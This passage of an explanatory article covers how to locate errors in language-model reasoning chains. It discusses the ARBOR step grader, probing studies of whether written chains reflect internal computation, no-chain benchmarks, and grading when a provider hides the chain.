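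2. The engine, an ordinary program, adds each step to the tree. It places a new result under the one it depends on and records the situation at that point, such as which numbers the solver has left. It also applies three "oracles", which use the rules of the task to check whether a result follows from what came before, whether a correct solution is still reachable, and whether a final answer is right.
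3. Eleven failure rules compare each step with the tree as it stood before that step. Four concern repetition, three concern leaving work that could succeed or has already succeeded, and four concern unsupported deductions.

The next table applies these rules to an imaginary response. The numbers are 2, 2, 3 and 3.

| Step | What the model writes | Operation | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 3 = 6 | Derive | None |
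| 2 | 6 × 2 = 12 | Derive | None |
| 3 | 12 × 2 = 22 | Derive | Infeasible derivation |
| 4 | That isn't 24, so 3 + 3 doesn't work. | Close a branch | False rejection |
| 5 | 3 × 3 = 9 | Derive | None |
| 6 | 9 × 2 = 18 | Derive | None |
| 7 | 18 + 2 = 24 | Derive | Infeasible derivation |
| 8 | The answer is 3 × 3 × 2 + 2. | Commit | Premature finalization |

The first wrong step is step 3, but the answer depends only on steps 5 to 7. The first error among those steps is in step 7, where 18 + 2 should equal 20.

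This explains the answer better, but it doesn't fully explain the failure. If the model had multiplied 12 by 2 correctly at step 3, it would have solved the problem. Its mistake made it leave that branch for one that could not succeed, since no combination of 9, 2 and 2 makes 24. An error can therefore affect the outcome even if the answer doesn't depend on it. The same is true of the unused errors in *ReasoningFlow*, so a grader should also report any branch that the model rejected by mistake.

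False rejections don't usually cause a wrong answer, at least in these tasks. Qwen3-8B returned to a wrongly rejected branch only about 5 percent of the time. But responses with a false rejection were slightly less likely to end in a wrong answer than others of the same length on the same task, so the model often found another way to the correct answer.

### What lies on the path

Li and colleagues ran ARBOR on 11,718 responses from Qwen3-8B. A derivation is infeasible if its result doesn't follow from what the model had established. The table shows how often infeasible derivations lay on the path to the final answer.

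| Task | Infeasible derivations that lie on the path | Wrong answers with at least one on the path | Right answers with at least one on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | 6% | 35% | 15% |
| 24 Game | 14% | 65% | 1% |
| PlanBench | 9% | 79% | 13% |

As in *ReasoningFlow*, most errors don't contribute to the answer. But the few that do are much more common in responses with wrong answers than in those with right ones, especially in the 24 Game. Searching only the path therefore skips most of the irrelevant errors and still covers many of the important ones. It also leaves far less to read, because steps off the path took up 62 percent of the tokens in correct responses and 91 percent in incorrect ones.

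About a quarter of all wrong answers had no infeasible derivation on the path that led to them. Some were plans that stopped before reaching the goal. In others, the model had misread a clue or the starting position, so every later step looked sound.

A response that reaches the length limit before committing to an answer has no path to follow. This happened in 783 of the 877 failed ZebraLogic responses. Between 15 and 31 percent of Qwen3-8B's failed responses, depending on the task, contained a complete and correct solution at some point. In those cases, the useful step to identify is the one where the model left the correct solution, which may come long after its first error.

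### How far to trust ARBOR's labels

Four language-technology researchers checked samples of the flagged steps. For unsupported deductions, they confirmed 78 percent of the steps that ARBOR had flagged, and ARBOR had flagged 80 percent of the steps they confirmed. Both figures were 9 percent for a seven-billion-parameter process reward model.

The recall of 80 percent is probably an overestimate. The reviewers saw only steps that at least one method had flagged, so the total leaves out errors that every method missed. Of the 44 confirmed errors, 35 came from ARBOR's own sample. The other nine came from steps flagged by the process reward model or by a method that looks for low-confidence text, and ARBOR had flagged only one of those nine. Some of the nine may be kinds of error that ARBOR's rules don't cover, and ARBOR is likely to miss other errors of those kinds.

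The comparison also favours ARBOR because its oracles encode the rules of each puzzle and can compute whether a solution is still possible. The process reward model was trained to score mathematics solutions and had no such solver. A fairer comparison would use a judge with access to the same solvers. The results show that exact knowledge of the task is very useful, but not how much of the advantage comes from the tree.

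Li and colleagues limit ARBOR to tasks with checkable answers and a finite number of possibilities, which excludes mathematical proofs and open-ended work. They also developed and tested its parser only on Qwen3 models. The parser would need to be retuned and checked again for another model family, because a wrongly parsed step can put a wrong result in the tree.

### Computation that leaves no text

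All these methods look for errors in what the model wrote. But a model may write its answer before its steps, as Mistral 7B did in one of the arithmetic procedures, or compute a value internally and then describe a different way of getting it. In either case, the first wrong line may not be where the computation went wrong.

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) looked for intermediate values inside nine models. CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for the reasoning chain. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The model writes that B is 5 and then that A is 6.

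At each token, a model computes a long list of numbers called its hidden state. Kudo and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the values of A and B from it. Before Qwen2.5-7B began its chain, the best probes read B correctly 50.5 percent of the time and A 17.9 percent of the time. During the chain, they read B correctly every time and A 97 percent of the time.

Kudo and colleagues also replaced parts of the hidden state with the corresponding parts from another problem. Replacing them within the chain could change the final answer to the other problem's, but replacing them within the question had little effect. They conclude that the models work out each value as they write the chain, and that the chain faithfully reflects the computation.

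A model can write a wrong value even if it had the right one earlier. When Llama 3.2 3B wrote a wrong value, the probe had often detected the correct one a little earlier. A grader would place the error at the right line but might wrongly conclude that the model couldn't do the calculation.

### Testing the probes

In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) argues that probes are weak evidence whether they succeed or fail. The study uses minimal pairs, prompts that differ in a single token, so any later difference in the hidden state must come from that token.

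A probe's failure to find a value doesn't show that the value is absent. In four models, comparing minimal pairs revealed, at the end of the prompt, a digit that the model only had to copy from the question. An ordinary probe, which is given one prompt at a time, read this digit at most 52 percent of the time, even with 45,000 training questions.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the value. Shalev Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country a given city is in. From the middle layers on, a probe at the last token of the prompt identified the country at least 92 percent of the time. Replacing the hidden state at that token with one from a prompt about another country had no effect on the answer in the layers tested, but replacing it at the city's name changed the answer to the other country's capital in more than 80 percent of cases.

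The same study retested the claim of Kudo and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B, first without a written chain. One test used pairs of problems with the same answer but different intermediate values. For example:

- Problem 1: B = 3 and A = 4 + B, so A = 7.
- Problem 2: B = 5 and A = 2 + B, so A = 7.

If the model works out B early and carries it forward, moving the hidden state from problem 2 into problem 1 should make it compute 4 + 5 and answer 9. When Shalev Merin replaced the state at all five tokens between B's equation and the token just before the answer, the answer changed as predicted in only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of pairs. Replacing the state at one of the numbers in B's equation produced the predicted change in about 90 percent. The model therefore doesn't seem to carry B forward by itself, which supports Kudo and colleagues.

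In a second test, which used pairs with different answers and the same added number, replacing the five tokens produced the other problem's answer in 8 percent of pairs, mostly because of the equals sign just before the answer. Something that depends on B may therefore be present slightly before the model writes its answer.

The test is inconclusive with a written chain. In the original format, the chain repeats B's equation before solving it, so the model can compute B at that point whether or not it had done so earlier. In a shorter format without the repetition, replacing the whole state at the end of B's equation changed the written value in 96 percent of pairs. Replacing only the trace of the copied digit had the same effect, while replacing only the part specific to B changed the value in 2 percent of pairs.

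Shalev Merin's retest covered one of the nine models and one type of problem. It weakens the argument that a value is absent because a probe can't read it, but not the finding that changing the hidden state within the chain changes the answer. In short sums like these, a grader has fairly good reason to treat the written steps as part of the computation. That is less certain when a model can recall the answer or work it out without writing anything.

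### Chains that models complete without writing

One arithmetic task in *nocot-bench*, which tests models without letting them write out their reasoning, gives a starting number and a list of steps, such as "If it is even, halve it; if it is odd, add 5." The model must report only the final number. The standard problems have between 2 and 8 steps, and a harder set has 12. *The NCRI domains* reports that at least two models did significantly better on every harder set in the benchmark's index than they would have by always giving the most common answer. Some models can therefore get at least part of the way through 12 dependent steps without writing any intermediate results for a grader to check.

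This doesn't mean they carry out all 12 steps correctly. Always giving the most common answer would score 14 percent on the standard problems as a whole and 10 percent on the 12-step set. The same strategy would score under 4 percent on a task that asks for the value of a long arithmetic expression.

The conditional steps can also cancel earlier errors, as rounding does. The 20 possible starting numbers lead to only eight different answers in one published six-step problem and to six in the published 12-step example. A model that makes an early mistake therefore has a fair chance of still reaching the right answer, and without a written chain the grader can't detect the mistake.

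### When the grader cannot see the chain

Sometimes a model writes a chain but the provider doesn't release it. Woodward and colleagues wanted chains from strong models to train their own, but took them from open-weight models because they couldn't access the full chains of leading proprietary models. *ReasoningFlow* and *ARBOR* also cover only open-weight models, so it is uncertain how well their results describe the strongest systems.

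If the provider shows only the answer, the grader can still mark it but can't locate the error. Suppose a model gives 14 for the five-step procedure, as in run A, when the correct answer is 8. If the model worked in whole numbers or simple decimals and made only one slip, the slip could be in any of four steps.

| Step with the slip | Value the model had | Values that follow |
|---|---|---|
| S4 | 7 instead of 4 | S5 = 3.5, S6 = 21, S7 = 14 |
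| S5 | 3 instead of 2 | S6 = 18, S7 = 14 |
| S6 | 18 instead of 12 | S7 = 14 |
| S7 | 14 instead of 8 | None |

Only S3 is unlikely, because it would have to be about 7.29. With two or more slips, there are many more possible explanations.

A summary of the chain can be worse than no chain, because it may point to the wrong step. In run A, the model wrote 3 for S5 and then correctly multiplied it by 6 to get 18. If the summary corrects S5 to 2 but keeps S6 at 18, the grader will conclude that the division was right and the multiplication was wrong. Woodward and colleagues banned rewriting in their own analysis to avoid such silent corrections.

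A grader without the chain can still use supplied runs, since these require only answers. If the model repeatedly gives 14 on its own but 8 when the prompt states that S5 is 2, the error is probably at S5 or earlier. Supplying S4 as well would narrow it down. This works best for mistakes the model makes every time, since a random slip may not happen again in the next run.

The grader can also ask the model to list its intermediate values in the visible answer. The grader can then check those values like any others, but the model may have recomputed them for the list, so they may differ from the ones it used in the hidden chain.
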